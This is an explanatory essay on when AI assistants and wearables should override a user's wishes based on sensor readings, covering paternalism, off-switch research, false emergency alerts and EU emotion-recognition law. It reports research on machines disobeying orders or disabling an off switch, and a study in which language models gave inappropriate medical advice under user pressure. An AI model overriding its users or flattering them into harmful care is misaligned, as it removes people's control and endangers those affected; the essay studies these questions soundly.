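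Her accuracy can also vary from day to day, which makes a stronger case for intervening. Suppose she is right only 60% of the time after a bad night and 97.5% of the time otherwise. If one night in five is bad, her overall accuracy is still 90%. But when she and the reading disagree, she is right only a third of the time after a bad night, compared with 93% of the time on other days. An assistant that uses her average accuracy would defer to her too much after bad nights and too little on other days.

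### Drunk, panicking or unable to speak

Alcohol and panic can lower a person's accuracy in the same way, but they can also make the reading worse. With invented figures:

| Condition | She is right | Reading is right | She is right when they disagree | Gain needed for each unit risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober and calm | 90% | 75% | 75% | 3 |
| Drunk, sensor unaffected | 60% | 75% | 33% | 0.5 |
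| Drunk, sensor less reliable too | 60% | 55% | 55% | 1.2 |
| Panicking | 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.33 |

The third row is more realistic than the second for a watch that uses heart-rate variability, which alcohol lowers.

Drunkenness also makes a choice less voluntary, so even a soft paternalist might accept a delay before the resignation email goes out. But the assistant needs separate evidence that the user is drunk, such as what she has told it. If it treats the disagreement itself as evidence that her judgement has failed, it could use any disagreement to justify overruling a user.

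The panic example shows why the table's last column matters as much as the one before it. Suppose a user with chest pain asks for an ambulance, and the reading suggests a panic attack. In the table, the user is right in only a quarter of such disagreements. If a needless ambulance does 1 unit of harm and an untreated heart attack does 100, blocking the call prevents 1 unit three times in four and causes 100 the fourth time, for an average net harm of about 24 units. An assistant should therefore be much slower to override a request for help than a refusal of it.

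Someone who can't speak hasn't expressed a wish, so there may be nothing to override. The assistant can then use the threshold rule for offering help. Silence isn't consent, though, and anything the person said earlier about such situations still applies.

### When a machine has reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same conflict mathematically, analyzing when a machine designed to benefit someone should let her stop it. The machine is uncertain whether an act would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to allow or stop it.

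Suppose the assistant is considering a softer plan. It estimates a 70% chance that the plan would help the user by 2 points and a 30% chance that it would harm her by 3. Doing nothing scores zero.

Soften without asking: 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5

Ask first: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

Asking scores higher because she accepts the softer plan when it would help and refuses it when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the act would help or harm her. Waiting helps because her refusal is evidence about what is good for her, so a machine that treats refusals as random events gains nothing by it.

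People also make mistakes. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, asking scores 1.17, still above 0.5. Ignoring the disruption of interrupting her, asking is better as long as she is right more than about 61% of the time.

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the softer plan would help. Acting without asking scores 1.75, while asking someone who is right 90% of the time scores just under 1.70, so the assistant acts without asking. But if the true chance is still 70%, acting scores only 0.5, while asking would have scored 1.17. An overconfident reading therefore gives the assistant the wrong answer and also removes its reason to check.

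Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that machines shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the model to any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

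The original game assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with another source might disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself. This limitation applies to the watch, whose pulse sensor is another source. Consulting the sensor instead of the user would make sense if her pulse were enough to establish what she needed, but it seldom is.

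In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that learns from a person's orders. Each option has features, such as the length and pace of a run, and only the person knows how much she cares about each one. She usually orders the best option but sometimes makes a mistake, more often when the options are almost equally good. The machine estimates her preferences from her series of orders, then picks the option that fits them best, even if she ordered something else.

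A machine that infers what a person wants from her orders, using a correct model of her, can do at least as well as one that follows every order, and better if she makes mistakes. It can do better only by disobeying, since a machine that obeys gets the same result she would have got. A person who makes more mistakes has more to gain in the end, but the machine learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

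This advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations, a machine whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the machine more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. If the watch's assistant represents a run only by its effect on the woman's sleep, pulse and race in June, it can't account for a promise to run with a friend who is having a bad month, and will treat her choice to run for that reason as a mistake.

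Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a machine to detect features missing from its model of a person's preferences. The machine obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed. The answer should nearly always be yes, because almost any sensible order is the best choice for someone. If the answer is often no, the model probably lacks something, and the machine should go on obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines might eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience until their models are better.

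These results come from equations and simulations, without human participants. The models also treat human mistakes as random, so the machine would infer that someone who overtrains every week, and regrets it each time, wants to overtrain.

### Reasons to step in

One argument for intervention centres on such regret and appeals to what philosophers call weakness of will. Dworkin admits that he neglects to fasten his own seat belt. He weighs the risk and the inconvenience much as everyone else does, then ignores the result. Making him wear the belt wouldn't impose a value he rejects. Someone else might know the statistics and sincerely think the inconvenience outweighs the danger. Dworkin considers that judgement irrational too, but finds interference harder to justify in that case.

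An observer can see only that both men are driving without seat belts. Similarly, sensor data may show that the woman is tired, but not whether she is breaking a resolution or acting on what she values. The assistant could claim that her "real" self wants to rest, but Dworkin distrusts this move and sees nothing to gain from denying that an interference is one. It would be better evidence if she had said, for example, that she always regrets training after a bad night.

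Others appeal to long-term welfare. Anderson and colleagues point out that a good parent doesn't grant every request for sweets, and a good mentor doesn't praise every idea. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) write in *Positive Alignment* that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. They compare an assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whom clients consult for superior knowledge and judgement.

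The comparison with a lawyer supports giving unwelcome advice more than overriding people, because the client still makes the final decision, as Laukkonen and colleagues stress. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. Anderson and colleagues would have an assistant begin with a nudge, then challenge the user openly, and suggest outside help when the stakes are higher. It would briefly explain each objection in terms of goals the user had stated. They caution that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. They also concede that letting users opt in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer them.

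Pleasing the user can also do serious harm. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 invented cases based on clinical guidelines. Language models played a doctor or vet advising a simulated parent, pet owner or adult child of an older patient. Sometimes the simulated user asked for care that was inferior under the guidelines, and kept asking for up to five exchanges.

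The researchers looked at cases in which a model had first answered a neutral question with appropriate advice. Claude Sonnet 5 later gave inappropriate advice in 19% of those cases when the conversation stayed neutral, and in 70% when the user wanted the inferior care. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 4% and 34%. Across six models, the increase ranged from 10 to 51 percentage points. An automated judge rated most of the resulting errors as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

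The true effect may be smaller. On a matched subset of the conversations, two medical trainees found increases of 20 and 17 percentage points, where the automated judge had found 47. The simulated users were also unusually persistent, and the study wasn't designed to estimate how often such failures happen in real life.

Most of these cases don't involve paternalism, because the user is deciding for a child, a parent or an animal. Mill's objection protects people's choices about their own lives, so it doesn't give a parent the right to choose worse care for a baby. But Mishra and colleagues also used 112 cases about older people to compare patients who spoke for themselves with adult children who spoke for them. The models deferred to both about equally. When an adult child asked for the inferior care, the models seldom asked what the patient wanted.

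These findings are a strong argument against changing advice under pressure, but a weaker one for overriding a request, because an assistant can keep its advice and still comply. It can repeat "I would rest tonight" through five rounds of argument and then provide the hard plan. The test cases also had answers from clinical guidelines, while a watch's readings don't provide a comparable answer to whether a healthy adult should run this evening.

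### Reasons to hold back

Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Critics found this too generous. Dworkin quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who complained that Mill gave everyone the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires. Mill himself allowed exceptions, writing that the people who most need to become wiser usually want it least.

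How much weight an assistant should give the user's word over a watch's reading depends on the question. The user is close to the final authority on whether she feels stressed, and if the reading suggests otherwise, the watch is probably wrong or measuring something else. She has some authority on whether she needs rest, because she knows her plans and how her legs feel. She has almost none on whether her heartbeat is irregular, because she may not be able to feel it.

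Mill's other argument, as Dworkin interprets it, is that being able to choose is good in itself, however wise or foolish the choice. If so, the woman would lose something when the assistant decided for her, even if it had read her signals perfectly.

Dworkin replies that respect for choice can sometimes justify interference. Even Mill thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should not be enforced, because it would end the person's freedom to choose later. On this view, intervention is easiest to defend when it protects a person's ability to make future decisions, as with some addictive drugs. One hard run doesn't threaten that ability. Dworkin also considers how much a restriction takes away. Requiring a seat belt hardly affects the pleasure of driving, but banning mountaineering could deprive someone of an activity central to her identity. A committed runner might feel the same about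 an assistant that wouldn't let her train hard.

The assistant can also be wrong about what the user needs. Mill expected outsiders to interfere wrongly and in the wrong place, because they apply general assumptions to individual cases. Comparing a user's readings with her own baseline answers part of this objection, but the baseline doesn't include her reasons for running.

Dworkin puts the burden of proof on whoever intervenes, and requires evidence of both the harm and its probability. He would rather let two people ruin themselves than unjustly deprive one of liberty. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful override twice as bad as a failure to prevent harm, so the reading would have to be right in more than two thirds of its disagreements with the user. If the user is right 90% of the time and the two err independently, the reading would have to be right about 95% of the time. Wearables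 are far less accurate than that at reading stress or fatigue in daily life.

If an assistant can override a user for her own good, the company behind it or another party could also use that ability for their own benefit. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction, even when the user would benefit from less. The University of Pittsburgh lists corporate wellness programmes among the uses for its invention, and an employer that paid for the assistant might disagree with a tired employee about when she needs a break.

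Having the assistant do what users ask doesn't remove this conflict, since pleased customers also come back. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode of an assistant is optimised for and to publish how its tendency to agree or object changes with each update. Outsiders could then compare the assistant's behaviour with its stated purpose. Providers would still have a commercial interest, but they would find it harder to present that interest as concern for the user.

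### Instructions given in advance

Odysseus knew the power of the Sirens' song, so he ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thinks they were entitled to refuse when he asked to be untied. Even a sincere change of mind didn't oblige them to release him, since that was what he had wanted to guard against.

A user could give an assistant a similar instruction while she is calm: "If I've slept under five hours for two nights and ask for a hard session, show me this note and make me wait ten minutes." When the assistant later makes her wait, it goes against what she wants at that moment, but with her earlier consent. This answers two of the objections above, because she decided what would count as a mistake and chose the restriction herself.

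An instruction given in advance doesn't solve the problem of error. Odysseus's crew knew when they were near the Sirens, but a watch has to infer that its wearer is exhausted. If she needs rest on only 50 of 1,000 evenings and the reading is right 75% of the time, only about 14% of the watch's alerts are right. An instruction triggered by those alerts would usually bind her on an evening it wasn't meant for. Hours slept, the time of night or the number of drinks she has logged make better triggers, because she can check them.

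Mill trusted people's judgement of their own interests most when it rested on present experience, and least when they made irrevocable decisions about the distant future before having that experience. An instruction the user writes in January may be wrong for her by June, after months of training. Each instruction should therefore have an end date, and she should be able to cancel it. If she can cancel it instantly while exhausted, it is little more than a reminder. One solution is to make cancellations take effect the next morning. That delay is acceptable if the instruction only imposes a short wait before a training session, but she should always be able to immediately cancel an instruction that could stop her from calling for help.

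The instruction should also specify the condition and the permitted act. "Look after me when I'm tired" leaves the assistant to decide what counts as tiredness and what to do about it, much like what Dworkin calls a blank cheque.

Advance instructions may be most valuable to people who expect to lose the ability to speak for themselves. A woman with epilepsy could write, "If I don't respond for five minutes after a seizure, message my sister and tell her where I am, but don't send her my heart data." Contacting someone else is among the hardest acts for an assistant to justify without such an instruction, but here it would be doing what she asked.

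## What deployed systems do with a reading, and what the user can refuse

Some watches already follow an instruction much like the one the woman with epilepsy wrote. When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows a message that she can dismiss by tapping "I'm OK". If she is moving, it waits for her to respond and doesn't call anyone. If she has been still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with an alarm that gets louder, then calls the emergency services and sends her location to her emergency contacts. Some wearers rely on this feature without having chosen it, because Apple turns it on automatically for anyone who has entered an age of 55 or over.

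### Phones and watches that call an ambulance

iPhones and Apple Watches do something similar after a car crash. As Jalopnik's *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car* explains, the software first looks for signs that the phone is in a vehicle, such as a Bluetooth connection, engine noise or a rapid succession of Wi-Fi networks. It then uses changes in speed, force and air pressure to estimate how severe an impact was. Obozrevatel's *Функция iPhone и Apple Watch может спасти жизнь*, which relays Apple's instructions, gives the timing: an alarm for 10 seconds, then a 30-second countdown before the call. The whole wait was only 20 seconds when MacRumors (2023) described it. Crash detection is on by default, though the owner can turn it off.

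Detecting a crash is easier than detecting stress, because a crash is a physical event that someone can check afterwards, and what the user needs after one is rarely in doubt. Some people have clearly benefited from these systems. Entrepreneur's *A Cincinnati Father Collapsed Alone at His House* describes a man who passed out while taking out the rubbish and whose watch called 911 when he didn't respond. Doctors later found blood clots in his lungs. His case shows that the feature can work, but stories like it don't establish how often it does.

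The countdown failed to prevent many false emergency calls from ski slopes. In one week of January 2023, the dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 185 false calls from Apple devices, about twice its usual weekly number of calls, according to Entrepreneur. The Colorado Sun reported that nearby Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day from its four ski areas, and iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* adds that none had been a real emergency on the slopes. Android Authority explains that skiers could have cancelled the calls but didn't notice the buzzing and the alarm through their layers of clothing. The software treated their lack of response as a sign that they couldn't answer. Apple later said that updates had reduced the number of mistaken calls.

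In Taché, a rural municipality in Manitoba, drivers leave their iPhones on the roof of the car and pull away. The phone sets off crash detection when it hits the road, and nobody is there to cancel the alert. The fire chief still recommends keeping the feature on. HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge* reports that one alert in 2026 led his crew to a burning wreck involving two lorries, and that they were on their way before anyone had called.

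### How many calls are false

Reports from ski resorts and one fire department don't show how common false calls are in general, but other organisations have counted theirs. RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) covers eCall, a system in newer British cars that dials 999 after a serious crash or when an occupant presses a button. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* follows 216 Czech users of emergency devices. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* tested a fall detector in the daily lives of 23 people at high risk of falling. Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025) reports an estimate from control centres in Bavaria.

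| Where the count comes from | What set off the alarm | How many were false or unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| RAC Foundation, calls in 2024 | Crash sensors in the car | About a third |
| RAC Foundation, calls in 2024 | A button in the car | About three quarters |
| *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* | Mostly a button on the device | 55% accidental; only 17% needed intervention |
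| *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* | Movement of the phone | 62.5% |
| HeadTopics, Taché in 2026 | An impact detected by an iPhone | 8 of 12 |
| Euro Security, Bavaria | Automatic emergency calls | Over 90%, by the control centres' own account |

In Britain, more than 85% of eCall alerts in 2024 came from the button, which the report attributes to misuse, poor interface design, system faults and dealers demonstrating the car. A button press shouldn't be assumed to be more reliable than a sensor, and an assistant that treats every tap on "Yes" as consent will sometimes act on an accidental tap.

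The phone study is an extreme example of the base-rate problem. Its detector classified 14.9 million movements over 2,070 days and raised about 45 false alarms, or roughly 3 per million movements. It also caught 27 of the 37 real falls, but falls were so rare that false alarms still outnumbered correct ones. About 42% of the false alarms were stumbles, which are real but less serious events. Someone who stumbles often might welcome a question about it without wanting an ambulance called.

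Many of these errors burden people other than the user. Cook County, Minnesota, has one dispatcher on duty at a time, who must call back after each alert to find out whether it is real. An official there told Fox Business that false calls had taken up nearly 30 hours of staff time (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*). Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) mentions more than 300 accidental alerts in one weekend in Waukesha County, Wisconsin. The rule for deciding when to offer help compared the user's benefit with her own annoyance, but an assistant that can call 911 also has to account for people whose calls go unanswered while a dispatcher handles a false alert.

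False alarms can weaken the response to real ones. Taché's fire department no longer sends a full team to an iPhone alert, so a smaller crew responds first even when a driver has crashed.

### When a watch can't find a pulse

Google's Pixel Watch 3 comes closest to covering every step from body signal to action. It checks for a sudden loss of pulse, the main outward sign of cardiac arrest. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes three checks. First, the optical sensor has to lose most of its pulse signal while the arm is still. A trained model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped. Finally, extra lights and sensors are used to look for a weak pulse the first sensor might have missed.

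If all three checks agree, the watch prompts the wearer to respond. It starts with a message and strong vibrations, then adds a sound. She can cancel by tapping a button or turning her wrist. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to call the emergency services.

In one study, the watch showed these prompts 16 times and the wearers cancelled 15 of them. Without the prompts, the watch might have placed 16 calls instead of one. But the wait delays help for someone whose heart really has stopped. According to Shah and Sunshine, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation, so a 35-second wait would lower it by about 4 to 6%. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, but it would be much worse if the watch waited five minutes.

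Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, report one unintentional call per 21.67 years of wear. At that rate, a million wearers would place about 46,000 unneeded calls a year. But the estimate is based on a single call, so the true rate could plausibly be from one in about 4 years to one in more than 800. The watch detected 67% of simulated cardiac arrests, in which a tourniquet cut off the blood supply to the wrist.

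Simulated arrests are a sensible substitute because researchers can't wait for hundreds of volunteers to have real ones. Evidence from real arrests is only beginning to appear. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) describe one patient at the end of life. They believe theirs is the first detailed account of a smartwatch detecting a spontaneous arrest.

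The possible benefit is large. Shah and Sunshine cite survival rates in the Seattle area of 20% when someone witnesses a cardiac arrest and 4% when nobody does, and suggest that the watch could turn an unwitnessed arrest into a witnessed one. That is probably too hopeful as a forecast of lives saved, because a watch, unlike a witness, can't start chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way.

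An alert can do harm even if it doesn't call anyone. In the trial behind *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, 15 of the 85 people given Samsung watches received a warning of an irregular heart rhythm within two weeks, but a patch that recorded the heart's electrical activity found no such rhythm in 10 of the 15. One person received 13 false alerts. People with false alerts felt less physically well and less confident about managing their symptoms. The study can't prove that the alerts were the cause, because only ten people had false alerts and chance and biology determined who got them, but repeated warnings of a possible heart problem do give people some reason to worry.

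### Warnings for drivers

Cars can also warn drivers before a crash. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required a drowsiness warning in every newly registered car since July 2024, and a distraction warning since July 2026. Some drowsiness systems rely on steering and lane position. Distraction systems follow the driver's gaze, so they can detect that she has been looking at her lap for several seconds without having to infer her emotions.

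Both systems warn the driver and leave the driving to her. If a warning is wrong, she hears a needless beep and carries on, though she may start ignoring warnings if too many are wrong.

In the 2021 infrastructure law, the US Congress told the road-safety regulator to require new cars to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The law set a November 2024 deadline for the final rule, but by then the regulator had published only an early notice asking for comments.

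A car that won't start when it detects an impaired driver overrides that driver's choice, but largely to protect other people, which even Mill allowed. The difficulty is that even an accurate detector would stop some sober drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in 1,000 involves an impaired driver and that the detector is right 99.9% of the time with both impaired and sober drivers. Over a million trips, it would stop 999 impaired drivers and 999 sober ones. A stranded sober driver would need some way to challenge the reading, but a drunk driver could use any easy method too.

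### Chatbots that act on distress

A chatbot can draw only on the user's words, and its actions can be much harder to notice. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages to a model other than the one the user had selected. When its software detected signs of acute distress, the message went to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. OpenAI said it did this because such models follow its safety guidelines more consistently. It described the switch as temporary and limited to individual messages, and said that ChatGPT would name the model in use if the user asked.

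Many paying users had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, for its warmth. They objected that OpenAI was replacing it in the middle of a conversation without telling them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which ended the dispute over that model but left open whether a user should know when software has classified her as distressed.

For most people, a mistaken switch does little damage. A novelist working on a bleak chapter might get a more cautious answer than she wanted and try again. A short notice with a button to switch back would let her correct the mistake at once, though a person who really is in distress may not want to read that a computer has detected it. Even so, a silent switch can mislead users about what they are getting, just as labelling an easy training plan as a hard one would.

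Alerting another person is more serious. OpenAI's parental controls, also launched in September 2025, can notify a parent with a linked account when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. Trained staff review the conversation before an alert goes out. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent. In August 2025, it had said it might report a conversation to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time, it was not reporting people at risk of harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

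The countdown on an Apple Watch lets the wearer stop a false alarm. Human review in ChatGPT partly serves the same purpose, but it requires a stranger to read a private conversation and decide whether the alarm is false. The watch also messages contacts the wearer has entered, whereas ChatGPT alerts a teenager's parent, and the teenager can't choose someone else.

The watch makes a loud noise before it does anything drastic, but the model switch happened quietly. The switch would have been the easiest of these actions to reverse, while an alert to a parent is among the hardest. An ambulance crew can turn round when they learn that nobody is hurt, but a mother can't forget reading that her son may be suicidal. If the alert was wrong, he may also tell the chatbot less, and perhaps her too.

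### What people accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their past conversations. Their software first extracts facts from a user's messages, then draws conclusions that go beyond them. For example, if someone asks for help with a sick-leave email and mentions that she can still finish some work tonight, the software might infer that she feels pressure to work while ill.

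Each participant picked inferences that stood out, usually six, and the software added six that it scored as especially sensitive. They rated 215 inferences in total. Most reacted with curiosity, and average comfort was about 4 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2.

Participants rated 22 inferences as wrong and uncomfortable, such as one that treated a single request as a habit. They rated another 15 as accurate and uncomfortable, including one that connected legal records with the user's gender identity. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes of the first kind, but it could also draw more correct conclusions that users would rather it hadn't.

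Participants also thought that 23 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate weren't worth the system knowing. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Users might react the same way to an assistant that reads their stress correctly but can't explain what the reading is for.

Participants' comfort depended on whether an inference surprised them as well as on its content. Among intrusive inferences, they gave expected ones an average comfort rating of 3.17 and surprising ones 1.74. Most participants questioned how the software could have made such inferences. These results favour telling users in advance what an assistant tries to infer, although the study didn't test whether a warning would reduce the discomfort.

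People also cared about who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that could act on the user's behalf. Several participants wanted to approve each action by such tools. One thought visible recommendations were less intrusive than an unseen change in how the chatbot talked. ChatGPT users objected to a similar change in September 2025.

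These results probably make inference look more acceptable than it would be in practice. The participants knew a lot about AI, used chatbots often and were willing to upload their conversations for research. Nobody had acted on the inferences they were judging, either. A person who finds "you seem isolated" interesting in a study may resent the same inference when it leads an assistant to message her sister.

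*The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (Andalibi and Buss) reports a more negative response from interviews with 13 American users, many of whom found emotion recognition on social media invasive and frightening. One compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. Some participants' objections depended on what a company would do with the information, but others found the practice unacceptable for any purpose. Participants expected to post less, write more vaguely or leave the platform. If an assistant's users did the same, it would lose the honest wording it relies on most to infer their needs.

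Andalibi and Buss also cite a British survey in which 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, 30.6% accepted it if the data were anonymous, and 8.2% accepted it when linked to them personally. An assistant that helps one person with her own stress has to link the reading to her. But the survey asked about settings such as social media, where people hadn't chosen an assistant to look after them, while the ChatGPT users were reacting to actual inferences about themselves. These differences may explain much of the gap between the survey's results and those users' curiosity.

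### Leaving the decision with the user

Asking before acting has the strongest support because, in the pulse study, a prompt stopped 15 of 16 unneeded calls. It also suits smaller decisions. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a prototype headset that suggests help and lets the wearer accept with a nod or another small gesture. Ten people compared it with an assistant that waited for spoken commands. Interactions took longer with the prototype (28.5 seconds against 16.4) because the wearer had to confirm the suggestions. However, people rated its mental demand lower (21 out of 100 against 65) and liked it better (6.0 out of 7 against 3.8).

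The study shows that people will tolerate a confirmation step, but it didn't include an assistant that acted without asking. It also changed two things at once, since the prototype both started the conversation and allowed silent replies. Jung and colleagues propose that users should be able to postpone or modify an action as well as reject it. A user could then answer "Ask me after dinner," which a single Cancel button doesn't allow.

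A developer also has to decide what the system should do when the user doesn't respond. If a watch loses the wearer's pulse and she doesn't respond, it can reasonably call for help, because she may be unconscious and a long delay could kill her. But a running plan should stay the same if she doesn't answer "Would you like an easier run?" The skiers show what happens when a system assumes that people can't answer a question they simply haven't noticed.

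Showing uncertainty takes little effort, and some systems already do it better than others. An iPhone's recorded message tells the dispatcher that its owner "was in a severe car crash", although only 4 of the 12 alerts in Taché were genuine. The Pixel Watch reports that a wearable detected a suspected loss of pulse, which gives the dispatcher a reason to check. Showing uncertainty could also help with irregular heartbeat alerts. In 19 of the 35 false alerts from the Samsung watches, the heart was beating in its normal rhythm and the optical signal was noisy. "The signal was unclear, so please sit still and measure again" would have been a better message than a warning about the heart.

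Tentative wording may lead people to ignore correct alerts. These studies don't show which wording strikes the best balance, and it probably differs between a heart warning and a suggestion to take a break. A developer could test several versions and count both the false alarms people act on and the real problems they dismiss.

Corrections work best when the user can see what led to the reading. Monteiro and colleagues linked every inference to the messages it was based on, and participants used those links to work out whether the software had invented something or misread the context. One participant wanted to be able to tell the chatbot that it was wrong and that she had only asked once. Apple lets wearers correct its fall record simply by answering that they didn't fall. Otherwise, the Health app stores the fall.

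Inferences from body signals are harder for users to check. A user can recognise a sentence she typed last month, but she can't tell from a graph of her skin conductance why it rose. The assistant would need to show the time, her activity and any calendar entries beside the reading. Checking takes effort, and a user who has to review every inference will soon accept them all without looking. Corrections can also remove accurate information. An older man who is embarrassed about falling may tell his watch that he didn't, and his record will then be missing a fall that could have worried his doctor.

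Remembering a refusal saves the user from having to repeat it. If the woman with the watch says "Don't ask about my sleep before a run", she shouldn't get the same question before her next run. But a refusal can outlast the reason for it. Some ski resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their devices or turn crash detection off. A skier who turns it off and forgets to turn it back on drives home without protection, even though Apple designed the feature for car crashes. Turning it off on an iPhone also turns it off on the owner's watch.

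A narrower setting, such as "off until I leave the resort", would avoid this. Apple already offers something similar for fall detection, which a wearer can turn on at all times or only during workouts. Monteiro and colleagues found that some participants similarly wanted inferences drawn for one task to expire when the task ended. More precise settings are also harder to understand, and someone wearing ski gloves may just choose "off".

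Processing data on the device keeps the raw signals away from the company and everyone else. Apple analyses crash data on the phone and deletes it afterwards, unless the owner has agreed to share it. The Pixel Watch processes all its pulse data on the watch. The EU regulation requires cars to delete the data used for drowsiness and distraction warnings immediately after processing, and forbids giving third parties access to it. Participants in the ChatGPT study reported low comfort with outside recipients, which suggests that users would value these limits, although nobody asked them about on-device processing.

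A small device has limited battery and memory, so Google's watch runs its first check on sensors that are normally already on, and turns on extra ones only when the pulse seems to have stopped. An assistant built on a large language model can't economize as much, and may have to send at least a summary of the readings to a server. Local processing also doesn't keep the result private once the watch acts on it, since an emergency call tells a stranger where the wearer is and that something may be wrong with her.

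Deleting readings can also hide mistakes from the developer. If a watch deletes its readings, nobody at the company can later examine why it wrongly called an ambulance for a skier. Apple invites users to volunteer their data for this purpose, but the people who volunteer may not be the ones the system misreads most often.

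## What the law forbids and what it requires

Some laws restrict software that infers how people feel. Others require a service to detect when a user is in distress and respond. These laws seldom conflict, because the restrictions mostly cover measurements of the body, while the duties mostly depend on what the user says or writes. But a company that sells one assistant in several countries has to follow both.

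### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as AI for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* splits this definition into three elements: the system must identify or infer something, the thing inferred or identified must be an emotion or intention, and the system must use biometric data to do it.

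*Teaching without emotions* describes biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes faces, voices, keystrokes and posture, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), which explains guidelines from the European Commission. The guidelines are the most detailed official account of these rules, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges.

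A pulse is a physiological characteristic, so a watch that infers stress from it probably falls within the definition. The one argument against this is that a heart rate of 88 can't identify anyone. *Recital 14*, on the European Commission's website, ties the meaning of biometric data to EU data-protection law, where the term covers only data that can identify a particular person. But the Act's own definition leaves that condition out, so a developer would be unwise to rely on this argument.

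The definition does not cover written text. If the woman with the watch types "I'm exhausted", software can infer her mood from the words without counting as an emotion recognition system. It may count as one if it also measures how long she pauses between keys.

| What the assistant does | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Infers sadness from typed words | No, because text isn't biometric |
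| Infers sadness from typing rhythm | Yes |
| Detects a smile | No, because it only detects a visible expression |
| Infers happiness from the smile | Yes |
| Infers fatigue from slow blinking | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers stress from a strained voice | Probably |

Whether the emotion-recognition rules apply depends on the type of data, regardless of how much it reveals. The rules cover data from a person's watch but not her messages to a chatbot, even though a year of those messages may reveal far more about her moods.

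### Is stress an emotion?

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* reproduces the Act's list of examples, which includes happiness, sadness, anger, excitement and shame. The same recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Stress, the state that most wearables claim to measure, appears in neither list.

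Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* argues that the Commission's guidelines seem to treat stress as an emotion. Under the guidelines, the medical and safety exceptions do not cover general monitoring of stress at work, and no exception would be needed if stress were a physical state.

The rules are awkward for developers because a low RMSSD can follow either a stressful meeting or several short nights. A developer who labels the result "stress" would probably be inferring an emotion, but one who uses the same formula and labels it "fatigue" might not be. Renaming the score shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules if the assistant still responds to it as stress.

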